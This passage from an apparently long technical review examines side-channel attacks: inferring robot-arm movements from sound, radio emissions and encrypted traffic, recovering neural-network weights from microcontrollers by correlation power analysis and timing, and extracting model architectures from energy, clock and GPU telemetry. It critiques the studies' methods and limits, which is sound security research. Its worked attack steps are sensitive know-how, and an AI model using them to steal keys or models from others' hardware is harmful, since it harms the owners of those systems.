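| X and Z | 68% | 65% | 100% |
| Y and Z | 85% | 78% | 95% |
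| X, Y and Z | 72% | 67% | 94% |

Overall accuracy was 75% for sound and 96% for radio, compared with 14% for random guessing. Vertical movement was among the hardest to identify by sound and the easiest by radio. Shah and colleagues suggest that the arm comes no nearer to the phone when it moves vertically. They also suspect that radio noise from the Y motor mixes with noise from the microprocessor beside it in the base. They tested neither explanation.

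Longer and faster movements gave mixed results. The distance rows show overall accuracy, while the figures for sound at higher speeds are average recall across the seven movements.

| Movement | Sound | Radio |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1 mm at 12.5 mm/s) | 75% | 96% |
| 2 mm | 76% | 91% |
| 5 mm | 72% | 78% |
| 10 mm | 57% | 89% |
| 25 mm | 64% | 96% |
| 50 mm | 74% | 96% |
| 25 mm/s | 66% | 84% |
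| 50 mm/s | 58% | 85% |
| 75 mm/s | 60% | 80% |
| 100 mm/s | 67% | 77% |

Distance has no consistent effect in either column. Higher speeds lower the radio figures, but almost entirely for movements that involve Y. At 100 mm per second, the classifier got 54% of Y movements right, compared with 96% for X and 100% for Z.

Shah and colleagues also claim that an attacker can infer how far or how fast the arm moved, but their tables show only that a classifier can often identify the direction of movement at various speeds and distances. The acoustic network has seven outputs, one for each direction, and none for speed or distance.

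Accuracy fell from 75% with the phone 30 cm away to 65% at 50 cm and 54% at 1 metre. At 1 metre, recall was still 76% for X but only 33% for the movement that combined all three axes.

The radio study also tested whether the weight of the arm's load, up to its limit of 1 kg, affected the signal, and found no measurable difference. The antenna couldn't detect whether the suction pump was on, either. The type of motor may explain why weight had no measurable effect. A stepper's driver normally holds the current at a set level whatever the load, so a heavier package barely changes it. Weight should be easier to detect in motors whose controllers adjust the current to the torque required.

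### Recognising whole tasks

An observer in a warehouse would care more about tasks than about single movements. Shah and colleagues programmed four tasks: pushing an object, pulling it, picking it up and placing it elsewhere, and packing. The classifier only had to identify which of the four produced a given sound or radio signal. It did not recover the arm's path, although the researchers describe the result as reconstruction.

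The classifier's overall accuracy with sound was 64%. Recall was 96% for pick-and-place and 100% for packing, but 59% for pulling and 16% for pushing. A pull is roughly a push in reverse, and the classifier had little to distinguish them because it used averages over each recording, which discard the order of events.

The classifier was more accurate with radio. It identified every task correctly in the first of three sets of recordings. In the other two, its accuracy was 88%, and it recognised packing only 57% of the time. The study used only a fifth of its roughly 400 task recordings for testing, which leaves about seven for each task in each set. Four correct out of seven would give 57%, and a perfect score on seven recordings is weak evidence that the classifier would be as accurate on more.

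### Why call audio scored higher

Hospitals sometimes stream operations for teaching, so Shah and colleagues asked whether someone listening to such a call could still identify a robot's movements. They passed their recordings through Opus, the audio format behind most internet calls, and simulated losing 1% to 50% of the audio packets. Accuracy on the baseline movements rose from 75% to about 90%, and fell only slightly at the highest losses. They suggest that the parts of the signal Opus prioritizes and preserves include the information about movement.

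However, compression can't add information about the robot, so the higher score means that the first classifier failed to use some of the information in the original sound. Opus may have removed noise that interfered with classification, or the difference may come from how the networks were trained. The first network went through the data 1,000 times in batches of 32 recordings, while the network for call audio went through it 100 times in batches of 256. For the same amount of data, the first network had about 80 times as many weight updates, and so far more opportunity to memorise its training examples. Training both networks the same way would help to separate these explanations.

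The small effect of packet loss is also suspicious. A movement of 1 mm at 12.5 mm per second lasts about 80 milliseconds, or four Opus packets at the usual 20 milliseconds each. If half the packets disappear at random, about one movement in 16 should lose all four. Yet at 50% loss the classifier still identified every X movement. Each recording may have contained useful sound from before or after the movement, or the classifier may have been recognising the background of a recording session. Until someone repeats the test on recordings from another day, the 90% is not good evidence that calls make robots easier to identify.

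### How far the results carry

Both studies used one small arm, and neither tested a larger arm, a drone or a legged robot. Shah and colleagues expect larger robots to leak too, because they have more motors and draw more power, but say an attacker would have to find the right frequencies again. Many larger robots use motors with continuous feedback instead of steppers, so the simple link between counted steps and distance may not hold for them. Jamarani and colleagues' test on a second printer is some evidence that an attack developed on one machine can work on another of the same model, but the arm studies include no comparable test.

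The movements were also scripted, and some of the task recordings in the radio study were copies of existing ones, altered to imitate wear and drift. If a recording was used for training and its copy for testing, or the reverse, the test was easier than it looked. A real observer would also have to identify many movements in sequence. If errors are independent, the chance of getting ten in a row right is about 6% at 75% accuracy per movement and 66% at 96%.

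The acoustic recordings were made in a computer lab, where some chatter, typing and rolling chairs made far less noise than a warehouse full of conveyors would. Shah and colleagues filtered out a peak near 60 Hz that they took to be mains hum, and accuracy changed only from 75% to 74%. But mains current in Britain, where they work, alternates at 50 Hz, and the peaks at 150 and 200 Hz that they tentatively attribute to the robot are multiples of 50. The filter may have left most of the hum in place, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the attack works in noisy conditions.

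### A leak through encrypted traffic

An observer who can tap a robot's network connection doesn't need to be near its motors. Encryption hides the content of each message but usually not its size or timing, which can be enough to identify the robot's task. Tang, Barradas and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic*, using a Kinova Gen3, a commercial arm that researchers and healthcare workers use. The method doesn't rely on physical emissions, but the inference closely resembles the acoustic and radio attacks. In the University of Waterloo's *Robots are prone to privacy leaks despite encryption*, Tang compares it to noticing when two people talk and pause without understanding what they say.

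The arm performed four scripted actions: picking up and placing an object, pouring water, turning on a switch and pressing a key. The researchers recorded 50 examples of each, lasting 5 to 30 seconds, and varied the route, speed and position of the objects. Individual commands left recognisable patterns. The arm usually sent a long reply to a command to move in a straight line, while gripper commands produced packets of just over 100 bytes in each direction. The researchers slid a template of each pattern along the recording to find where it matched, then measured the number, length and spacing of the matches. A classifier combined these measurements with general statistics, such as the number of packets, and identified the action 97% of the time.

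Methods designed to identify websites from encrypted traffic did much worse on the same recordings. The best two reached 71.5% and 69.5%, while two deep-learning methods scored 29.0% and 26.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Tang and colleagues argue that these methods miss the precise timing of individual commands, and that the deep-learning ones had too little data. Their own method sometimes confused picking with pouring, and a switch with a key.

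The 97% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the matching threshold by comparing accuracy on the same 200 recordings. They also assume the attacker owns an identical arm and knows every action the target might perform. An arm in someone's home would do many other things, and a classifier limited to these four actions would have to label opening a curtain as one of them.

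## Recovering neural networks from small processors, 2018 to 2021

The attacks on printers and robot arms recovered movements, but a competitor might prefer the neural network that selects a machine's movements, because training one takes data, time and money. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers recovered networks from cheap microcontrollers, which are single-chip computers like those in fitness trackers and smart-home devices.

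### What a network computes

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, adds another learned number called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the bias and y the output. The most widely used activation function, ReLU, leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 3 and −4 and a bias of 1. Inputs of 2 and 1 give 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so the output is 3. Inputs of 1 and 2 give 3 − 8 + 1 = −4, so the output is 0.

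In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron, each neuron sends its output to every neuron in the next layer. A layer of 50 neurons feeding a layer of 30 therefore needs 1,500 weights. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, instead slide a small grid of weights across the picture, so each weight is used in many multiplications. To copy either kind, an attacker needs the architecture (the layers, their sizes and the activation functions), the weights and the biases.

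### Reading the architecture from a trace

A small microcontroller does this arithmetic one step at a time, so each step appears in a separate part of the trace. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues used this to recover whole networks in *CSI Neural Network* (2018), and presented a fuller version, *CSI NN* (2019), at the USENIX Security conference. They assume an attacker who has a legal copy of the device, can feed it random inputs and can see the outputs, but knows nothing about the network's design or training data.

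Their first target was the ATmega328P, the 8-bit chip on the Arduino Uno board. They cut open its package, held a near-field probe over it and recorded its electromagnetic emissions with an oscilloscope. Signals from the board marked the start and end of each computation. They expected better antennas to make the attack work on an unopened chip, but didn't test this.

In the trace, each neuron appears as a series of similar bumps, one per multiplication, followed by the pattern of the activation function. The researchers could count the neurons by eye in networks with up to three hidden layers, of 6, 5 and 5 neurons. The number of bumps per neuron also helps show where one layer ends and the next begins. In a larger network they could see 50 neurons with 20 multiplications each, which must all belong to a layer fed by 20 neurons. The count does not help when neighbouring layers are the same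 size, and in the small networks the researchers had little confidence in the boundaries they placed by eye. They therefore tested whether each new neuron takes the same inputs as the neurons before it, or takes those neurons' outputs and so begins a new layer. The correct assumption predicts the measured signal better.

An attacker can identify the activation function from how long it takes to run. The researchers recorded 2,000 traces for each of four common functions, with inputs between −2 and 2. The times below are in microseconds.

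| Function | Formula | Shortest | Longest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | the larger of x and 0 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Tanh | 2/(1 + e^(−2x)) − 1 | 52 | 211 | 185 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | 152 | 222 | 189 |
| Softmax | e^x for each output, divided by the sum over all outputs | 724 | 877 | 814 |

ReLU and softmax are easy to recognise from a single run. Tanh and sigmoid take almost the same time on average, so the attacker has to look at how the time varies with the input. The pattern for tanh is more symmetrical around zero. Code that always takes the same time would remove this clue, though it would usually run more slowly.

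### Correlation power analysis

The weights affect the trace too slightly to be read by eye. To find them, Batina and colleagues used correlation power analysis (CPA), which Méndez Real and Salvador credit to Brier and colleagues. It works in five steps:

1. Feed the device N known inputs and record a trace for each.
2. Pick a candidate weight and multiply it by every input.
3. Count the 1-bits in each product. These counts, h₁ to h_N, are the candidate's predictions.
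4. At each moment in the traces, compute the correlation between the predictions and the N readings, t₁ to t_N.
5. Repeat for every candidate and keep the one with the highest correlation.

The correlation is

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where h̄ and t̄ are the averages of the predictions and the readings. It runs from −1 to 1, and equals 1 when the readings rise in exact proportion to the predictions. Subtracting the averages removes the chip's constant power draw, and the denominator removes the scale, so the attacker doesn't need to know how much power one extra bit adds.

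Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the inputs are 1, 3, 5 and 7. The products are 3, 9, 15 and 21, or 11, 1001, 1111 and 10101 in binary, with Hamming weights of 2, 2, 4 and 3. On a noise-free chip that draws 10 units of power plus one per 1-bit, the attacker reads 12, 12, 14 and 13.

| Candidate weight | Products | Predicted 1-bits | Correlation with readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.43 |
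| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 6, 18, 30, 42 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1 |

For candidate 5, the predictions differ from their average by −1, 1, 0 and 0, and the readings differ from their own average by −0.75, −0.75, 1.25 and 0.25. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 0.75 − 0.75 + 0 + 0 = 0, so the attacker can reject 5.

The candidate weights 3 and 6 give the same predictions. Doubling a binary number moves its bits one place to the left without changing how many are 1s, so 3, 6, 12 and 24 all give the same counts. If the attacker can measure only the total count, trying more inputs won't tell them apart. An 8-bit chip helps the attacker because it stores a long number one byte at a time and each byte leaks separately. With an input of 85, a weight of 3 gives 255, whose low byte has eight 1s. A weight of 6 gives 510, which has seven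 1s in the low byte and one in the next.

Real traces are noisy, so wrong candidates also score above zero by chance. With N traces, these chance correlations are typically around 1/√N, or about 0.03 for 1,000 traces. Candidates close to the true weight are harder to rule out, because a slightly wrong weight still produces nearly the right product. This is less of a problem with ciphers, where an attacker can choose a step in which a slightly wrong key guess scrambles the prediction.

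### From whole numbers to real weights

Weights are rarely whole numbers. Batina and colleagues' first target stored them in the standard 32-bit floating-point format, which has a sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. The value is

±1.m × 2^(e − 127)

where m is the mantissa and e the exponent. The weight 2.43, for example, is 1.215 × 2¹. Doubling a number changes only its exponent, so the attacker can find the mantissa first and settle the factor of two afterwards. The researchers attacked the moment when the chip writes the product back to memory. This chip resets its data bus to zero before each transfer, so the Hamming weight suits it.

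They searched for the mantissa in two ways. In the first, they assumed that the weight lay between −5 and 5 and tried values 0.01 apart, using 1,000 traces. In the second, they guessed only the first seven mantissa bits, which leaves 128 candidates. For a true weight of 0.89, this search returned 0.890625, an error of 0.07%. A weight that close is almost as good as the original, whereas an attack on a cipher fails if it gets one bit of the key wrong. Searching the sign, the exponent and seven mantissa bits together means testing 2¹⁶ = 65,536 candidates.

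Once the attacker has the first layer's weights and activation function, they can calculate that layer's outputs for every recorded input. Those outputs are the second layer's inputs, so the attacker can repeat the search there with the same traces.

### The rebuilt networks

The researchers then moved to the Cortex-M3, a 32-bit processor running at 84 MHz on an Arduino Due board. Its signals were noisier, and recovering a weight took about twice as many traces. Collecting 200 extra traces took less than a minute. They rebuilt three larger networks on this chip:

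| Task | Structure | Original accuracy | Rebuilt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading secrets from power traces | Hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons | 60.90% | 60.87% |
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | Four hidden layers of 200 neurons | 98.16% | 98.15% |
| Recognising objects in small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Three convolutional, three pooling and one fully connected layer | 78.47% | 78.11% |

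The first network is itself a side-channel tool, of the kind that security laboratories use to test cryptographic devices. It has about 6,000 weights and ran in 9.8 milliseconds, or roughly 136 clock cycles per weight. The oscilloscope took about 760 samples per weight, so each multiplication was easy to isolate. The researchers still had to average ten runs for each trace, measure two layers at a time and realign the traces for every neuron.

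The digit network, with about 279,000 weights, is the most impressive of the three. The recovered and original networks differed in accuracy by one image out of 10,000 test images. The recovered weights were off by 0.0025 on average, the same as the average error from rounding to the nearest 0.01, the step size of the first search. One would expect this if the attack nearly always chose the best candidate. However, the paper doesn't give the number of traces for this network or explain how it fitted on the board. At four bytes each, the weights would need about 1.1 megabytes, roughly twice the Arduino Due's 512 kilobytes of flash memory.

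The photograph network stored its weights as 8-bit integers. When the chip stored each product in a longer format, the correct weight reached a correlation of only about 0.1 and took around 50,000 traces to identify. When the chip shortened the product to 8 bits first, the correlation rose to about 0.34 and 10,000 traces were enough. The pooling layers shrink the picture by keeping either the largest value in each small patch or the patch's average. An attacker can tell which method is used because finding the largest value requires comparisons, while averaging requires addition and division.

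Two networks can be similarly accurate and still give different answers. Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models*, separate accuracy, which is how well the copy does the task, from fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the original, mistakes included. Batina and colleagues report only accuracy. For the digit network that hardly matters, because two networks that are each right more than 98% of the time must agree on at least 96% of the images. The first network is right only 61% of the time, so the accuracy figures alone guarantee only 22% agreement. The close match between weights suggests that actual agreement is far higher, but Batina and colleagues could easily have reported a direct comparison.

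The 2018 version also included the reverse attack, in which the attacker knows the weights and wants to recover the input. The attacker may have only one run, but the chip multiplies each input by a different weight for every neuron in the first layer, so a single trace contains many multiplications of the same unknown number. The researchers cut the trace into one piece per multiplication and ran CPA across the pieces. They needed at least 20 multiplications to recover an input reliably.

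### Leaky Nets

CPA needs many traces and a clear signal. In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) showed that timing and simple power analysis, which looks for visible patterns in one or a few traces, could be enough. They placed a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line of each of three processors (the ATmega328P, an ARM Cortex-M0+ and a custom RISC-V chip) and sampled the amplified voltage 250 million times a second. They assumed an attacker who already knows the architecture and can choose every input.

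The attack works because ReLU takes a different amount of time for positive and negative totals. The attacker sets all inputs but one to zero, raises that one from 0 to 255, and watches for the change in timing. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron has a bias of 108 and small whole-number weights. An input with a weight of −3 brings the total to zero at 36, because 108 − 3 × 36 = 0. Inputs with weights of −1 and −7 make the timing change at 108 and 16. The attacker learns only the input values at which the timing changes, but together they fit only one bias, which the attacker can use to work out each weight.

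A positive weight would push the total further from zero, so the attacker first makes the total negative using a weight they already know. Setting the input with weight −1 to 200 gives 108 − 200 = −92, and raising an input with weight 4 to 23 then brings the total back to zero. For a 784-pixel image, trying every value of every input would take about 200,000 runs, but each run tests every neuron in the first layer at once.

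Floating-point weights require an extra step. None of the three processors had floating-point hardware, so they multiplied in software, and the running time depended on the mantissas. Maji and colleagues timed the multiplication of each of 128 weight mantissas by 128 input mantissas. On the ATmega328P, every weight mantissa produced a different timing pattern, so they could identify an unknown mantissa by its pattern. The crossing points then gave the exponents relative to one another. In their example, all the recovered weights and the bias were four times too large, which multiplies the neuron's ReLU output by four. The weights recovered for the next layer can compensate for this.

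Binary networks, whose weights are either 1 or −1, were even easier to recover. The chip takes extra cycles to negate an input when the weight is −1, so the attacker can read all the weights directly from the timing.

Maji and colleagues tested the method on a two-layer digit-recognition network. They recovered floating-point weights and biases to within 1%, and fixed-point and binary ones exactly. They also recovered input images exactly on the ATmega328P. When a program divides each pixel by 255 before using it, this chip's power trace shows a double peak for every 1 in the result. The same attack failed on the RISC-V chip because its hardware divider always takes 32 cycles.

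The experiments kept the chips' other circuits, such as communication links and data converters, inactive while the network ran. Maji and colleagues argue that this is realistic because a device normally collects its data before running the network. That seems plausible for a fitness tracker, but a robot's controller may have to read sensors and command motors continuously, which would make the timing harder to isolate.

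### What people concluded about larger models

From these results, Batina and colleagues claimed that they could attack networks with any number of layers or neurons, because the effort grows only in proportion to the network's size. They also said that the method could be "directly adapted" to graphics processors and FPGAs, citing other researchers' side-channel attacks on such chips. Batina and colleagues had not themselves recovered a neural network from either type of chip.

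Top Picks in Hardware and Embedded Security selected the work in 2020, and Batina, Bhasin and colleagues wrote in *SCA Strikes Back* that it "opens a new door" in neural network security. In their 2021 survey, Méndez Real and Salvador considered the attack more serious because it assumed the attacker knows little. They also misreported the average weight error as 0.0025% instead of the original 0.0025, which made the recovered weights look far more precise than they were.

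The claim about effort is reasonable if effort means the number of searches, which doubles when the number of weights doubles. A language model with 7 billion weights would need about 25,000 times as many searches as the digit network. But this estimate depends on every weight being as easy to isolate as those on a microcontroller, and on small errors not building up from layer to layer. Méndez Real and Salvador noted that nobody had yet measured how the attack's complexity and loss of precision grow in larger, deeper networks. They also pointed out that resetting the data bus to zero is a feature of microcontrollers.

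The same survey describes a 2020 attack by Xiang and colleagues on much larger networks. They measured the power consumption of a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, while it ran one of four well-known image networks, each with tens of millions of weights. A classifier identified the network correctly 96.5% of the time on average. The attack aimed only to identify the network from a known list, and it did not recover the values of the weights.

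Maji and colleagues were more cautious than Batina and colleagues about faster hardware. Specialised chips do many multiplications at once, so an attacker can no longer see when each one starts and stops. Maji and colleagues thought larger lookup tables and carefully chosen inputs might still work, but left this for later research. Graphics processors pose the same problem on a larger scale, and later attacks on them mostly targeted the network's architecture first.

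## Power and temperature readings available to software, 2020 to 2025

The attacks on microcontrollers required a probe or a resistor in the supply line, but larger processors measure their own power, temperature and clock speed to avoid overheating. Operating systems have often let any program read these measurements.

### From workload to clock speed

A processor's power management is a feedback loop. The workload sets the power, and nearly all of that power becomes heat. When power or temperature reaches a limit, the chip lowers its clock frequency and voltage, which slows the program and reduces power. Heat also raises power directly, because warm transistors leak more current. Intel's version of the loop, Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), enforces separate limits on average power over several seconds, about ten milliseconds and shorter periods, and keeps a running count of the energy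 used.

Every stage of this loop carries information about the workload. Suppose a chip is running at its power limit and receives new data that raise the activity factor by 3%. By the formula P = αCV²f, ignoring static power, V²f must fall by about 3%. If voltage and frequency fall in proportion, V²f varies with the cube of the frequency, so the frequency drops by about 1%. A job that took 10 seconds now takes 10.1, even though the program executes the same instructions, and someone without access to the power reading can detect the change by timing the job.

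### PLATYPUS

*PLATYPUS*, made public by Lipp, Kogler and colleagues in November 2020, showed that Intel's energy counter was fast enough to reveal cryptographic keys. Other researchers had already tried to recover keys from it, and one had concluded that it was too slow. On Linux, any program could read the counter from an ordinary file. Intel documented one update per millisecond, but Lipp's team found that the reading for the processor cores changed every 50 microseconds. A 3 GHz processor still runs 150,000 clock cycles in that time, so the team had to repeat whatever they wanted to measure.

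The energy use of each instruction was measured over 10,000 consecutive executions. On one laptop processor, generating a random number used 0.098 nanojoules, while an instruction that does nothing used 0.084. On a server processor, the do-nothing instruction and two simple arithmetic and logic instructions each used 0.1795 nanojoules. The energy used by a multiplication also varied with the Hamming weight of the number being multiplied, so correlation power analysis no longer required a probe.

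The researchers targeted an encryption key held inside the Linux kernel. Each reading covered 16,384 encryptions of a 16-kilobyte buffer, and 4 million readings took 50 hours. The attack recovered 15 of the key's 16 bytes and ranked the correct value second for the remaining byte. The researchers also recovered a key from SGX, an Intel feature that isolates a program even from the operating system. They reported that such attacks take 26 hours on a quiet machine and 277 hours in realistic conditions.

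Intel responded by updating the processors' internal code so that, when SGX is on, it is harder to tell from the reported energy which data an instruction is handling. An update to the Linux driver also stopped ordinary programs from reading the counter. However, an attack that recovers a neural network's architecture needs only the size and order of the network's calculations, so hiding differences between data values would do little to stop it if the attacker could still reach the counter.

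### Clock speed, temperature and a compass

*Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker doesn't need the energy counter, because a processor's clock speed depends on its power use, which depends on the data it is processing. In their slides, Wang and Paccagnella (2022) use a function that only adds two numbers as an example. Programmers had long protected cryptographic code by making it execute the same steps whatever the key, but those steps take longer when the clock slows down.

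The researchers used this to attack SIKE, an encryption method then being considered as a US standard, by timing a server's replies over a network. Cloudflare and Microsoft responded with changes that slowed their versions of SIKE by 5% and 11% respectively, according to Pwnie Awards' *The 2022 Pwnie Winner For Best Cryptographic Attack* (2022). Intel said that all its processors were affected. The researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, confirms the effect on several Intel and AMD models but leaves open whether it also occurs on Arm chips, the usual kind in phones and small robots.

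*Hot Pixels*, by Taneja and colleagues, extended this work to Arm chips and graphics processors. According to *Power-Related Side-Channel Attacks using the Android Sensor Framework*, by Oberhuber, Unterguggenberger and colleagues, *Hot Pixels* used variations in frequency, power and temperature to identify websites and steal pixels from a browser. In the pixel attack, a malicious web page embeds a page from another site, which the browser displays but doesn't let the malicious page read. The attacker applies a graphics filter that draws more power for some colours than for others. Over many repetitions, this difference changes the clock speed, so the drawing time reveals the colour.

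Oberhuber and colleagues then looked for power signals in sensors meant to measure other things. They tested 137 sensors on nine Android phones and found that 26 of them, or 19%, closely followed how busy the processor was. On a Google Pixel 6a, the magnetometer's correlation was 0.97, and in extreme cases a heavy workload turned the needle of a compass app by about 30°. A web page could use such sensors to steal a pixel every 5 to 10 seconds. At that rate, stealing a 32-by-32-pixel icon would take 1.4 to 2.8 hours. Google responded by rounding the magnetometer readings that Chrome gives to websites. Many drones and wheeled robots also carry magnetometers, but the study tested only phones.

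Power management can leak information even without a change in clock speed. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) studied the matrix-multiplication unit in recent Intel server processors, which switches itself off in stages when idle. Waking it can add up to 20,000 clock cycles to an instruction. An attacker's program on the same core can time its own use of the unit and infer whether another program has just used it. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to only some of its parts, this timing revealed which part had run.

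### DeepTheft: a network's layers from 1,000 readings a second

In *DeepTheft*, Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) found that a program inside a Docker container could still read real values from Intel's energy counter, even though Linux by then returned only zeros to ordinary programs. Docker isolates programs in containers so that several can share a machine. The researchers ran an image-recognition network in one container and the attacker's program in another, on a computer with an Intel Xeon W-2123. The attacker sent the network a batch of images, as a paying customer might, and recorded the energy used by the cores and memory 1,000 times a second.

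The researchers first had to find where each layer started and stopped. In one trace, a single convolutional layer took up more than half the readings, while a fully connected layer took up only one or two. They trained a neural network to label every reading by layer type. One part of the network, borrowed from software that outlines objects in medical images, detects shapes in the trace. Another part, a recurrent network, uses the readings before and after each one.

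Gao and colleagues added a second penalty to training because a labelling network judged only on the number of mislabelled readings could score well while ignoring short layers. To calculate the penalty, they average the probability given to the correct label over each layer's readings, multiply these averages together and take minus the logarithm of the product. Averages of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a product of 0.081, whether the badly labelled layer lasted 2 readings or 2,000. In a smaller version of the experiment, removing this penalty lowered the accuracy of the recovered layer sequence from 96% to 84%, and using the recurrent part alone lowered it to 54%.

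The attacker then needs each layer's hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number and size of its kernels (a convolutional layer's grids of weights). Kernel size has only a few common values, so a classifier can choose among them. The number of kernels has a much wider range, but it affects the amount of arithmetic in a predictable way:

O = C × K² × N × H × W × B

O is the number of multiplications, C the number of input channels, K the width of a kernel, N the number of kernels, H and W the height and width of the output, and B the number of images in the batch. A network estimates O from the layer's part of the trace. The attacker knows B and has already worked out C, K, H and W, so N is the only unknown left.

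For a layer with 64 input channels, 3 × 3 kernels, a 56 × 56 output and a batch of 128 images, each kernel adds about 231 million multiplications. If the attacker estimates 16 billion multiplications for the whole layer, the estimate of N, the number of kernels, is about 69, which the attacker rounds to 64 because designers usually choose powers of two. Any result between about 45 and 90 would also round to 64, so the attack can work even if the energy reading is quite inaccurate. The same rounding would give the wrong answer for a layer with 70 kernels.

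Gao and colleagues generated 11,152 architectures with 2 to 152 layers. Some were variants of the well-known VGG and ResNet families, and the rest were mostly random combinations of layers. They trained on 10,000 and tested on the other 1,152, using five image sizes for each. The recovered layer sequences were 99.75% accurate, or roughly one insertion, deletion or substitution for every 400 layers. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.6% for the hyperparameters and 98.9% for the number of kernels. If each layer's kernel count is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the attacker gets every count right in a 50-layer network about 60% of the time.

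The accuracy depended heavily on the conditions:

| Condition | Readings given the right layer type | Accuracy of layer sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Web server in a third container | 99.0% | 94.8% |
| Heavy load on the processor and memory | 71.3% | 46.7% |
| Different processor (Intel i7-4710MQ) | 79.8% | 59.8% |
| Different processor, after extra training on 100 architectures | 99.1% | 97.6% |
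| Clock speed instead of energy | 99.2% | 99.0% |

The web server ran with its default settings, and the researchers don't mention sending it any traffic, so it may have been almost idle. The change of processor is less of an obstacle for an attacker who knows the processor model, because they can buy one and record new training data.

Batch size may matter more for robots. The networks processed 64 to 256 images at once, and the average layer lasted 1,024 readings, or about a second. If a layer's running time falls in proportion to the number of images, an attacker watching a computer that handles one camera frame at a time would get only 4 to 16 readings for an average layer and none for many short ones. The results therefore apply to a server that processes images in bulk, and the attack might fail on a robot's vision system.

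The evidence from commercial clouds is also limited. Six of the 12 Amazon server types that Gao and colleagues tried let customers read the energy registers. They recorded a model's energy use on one of these six and got a trace of similar shape, but did not test the complete attack there. An attacker would also have to get onto the same physical machine as the victim. Docker's security team acknowledged the security gap in July 2023 and began preparing a fix.

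Even if that gap were closed, an ordinary program could still read the clock speed on the researchers' Ubuntu server. They suggest switching off Turbo Boost, the feature that raises the clock speed when there is power to spare. However, Intel said of Hertzbleed that processors slow down at their power limits with or without Turbo Boost, according to HKCERT's *New Hertzbleed side channel attack affects Intel AMD CPUs* (2022). Frequency scaling can also expose low-power processors. Malan, Peluso and colleagues (2023) used it to steal a network's architecture from processors of the kind found in edge devices.

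### Energon: transformers on graphics processors

The standard tool nvidia-smi reports the power and temperature of NVIDIA graphics processors and needs no administrator rights. In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues used it to study transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads that calculate in parallel how the words or image patches in the input relate to one another. In a translation model, encoder layers process the original sentence and decoder layers produce the translation one word at a time.

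The researchers began with a GTX 1660 Ti, a laptop graphics processor, and took seven readings a second. A small translation model drew about 6 watts while the encoder ran, then rose in steps to about 20 watts as the decoder added words. They attribute the steps to the decoder processing a longer text for each new word. Models with more layers drew up to 30 watts and showed more steps, while a convolutional network stayed near 27.5 watts. Software for large language models usually stores results from earlier words to avoid recomputing them, which would probably make the steps less distinct.

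The main experiments used an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre card. In each run, the card cooled to 28°C and then ran a model continuously for two minutes, while about 840 readings each of power and temperature were recorded. Each model had 100 runs. A classifier was trained on 80 of each model's recordings and tested on the other 20.

| What the classifier identified | Number of options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
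| Attention heads in nine custom language models | 4 | 100% |
| Layers in the custom models with 16 heads | 4 | 96.25% |
| Family of eight published language models | 4 | 89% on average |
| Attention heads in Google's T5 models | 4 | 100% |
| Layers in Meta's translation models | 2 | 100% |
| Family of eight published vision models | 4 | 84.75% on average |
| Attention heads within a vision family | 2 or 3 | 100% |

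The abstract's average of over 89% for family identification matches the results for the language models but not those for the vision models. Half the published language models belong to the T5 family, so always guessing T5 would score 50%.

The classifier could have achieved its perfect scores for attention heads without counting heads, because its test recordings came from the same models as its training recordings. The four T5 models have 8, 12, 16 and 32 heads, but they also differ greatly in overall size, so the classifier only had to recognise which of the four was running. The custom models provide somewhat better evidence, because two of them have 24 layers each but different numbers of heads. A stronger test would use a number of heads absent from the training data. Energon is better described as fingerprinting, whereas DeepTheft, which tested unfamiliar architectures, comes closer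 to recovering a design.

Starting every recording with a cool card also made the temperature more informative, because larger models heated the card faster and the classifier could use the whole heating curve. On a server that has been busy for an hour, the temperature would already have levelled off and would show little beyond average power. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that an attacker wouldn't need to wait for the card to cool, but their main results don't include a test on a warm card.

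The researchers assume that the attacker and victim rent separate parts of one card through Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), an NVIDIA feature that divides a card's memory and computing units. The parts still share the card's power and temperature sensors. With a matrix multiplication running alongside the victim's model, the classifier identified the language family 89.25% of the time on average, and accuracy fell only slightly with three or four processes. But NVIDIA doesn't offer MIG on the A40, so these tests probably ran on an undivided card. NVIDIA told the researchers that customers should disable telemetry for sensitive uses, including MIG, and that it was evaluating how much telemetry could safely remain available.

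Chaudhuri and colleagues also built substitute vision models from the recovered details and used them to design images that misled the original models about 93% of the time. The researchers don't compare this rate with that of substitutes with a different architecture, so it's unclear how much the leaked details helped.

### Why slow readings favour architecture over weights

None of the telemetry attacks on neural networks described here recovered individual weights. Architecture is easier to recover because each layer affects many readings. A layer that does more computation takes longer or draws more power, and the attacker can compare the pattern with thousands of examples. Knowing the architecture can also help an attacker later estimate the weights from the model's answers.

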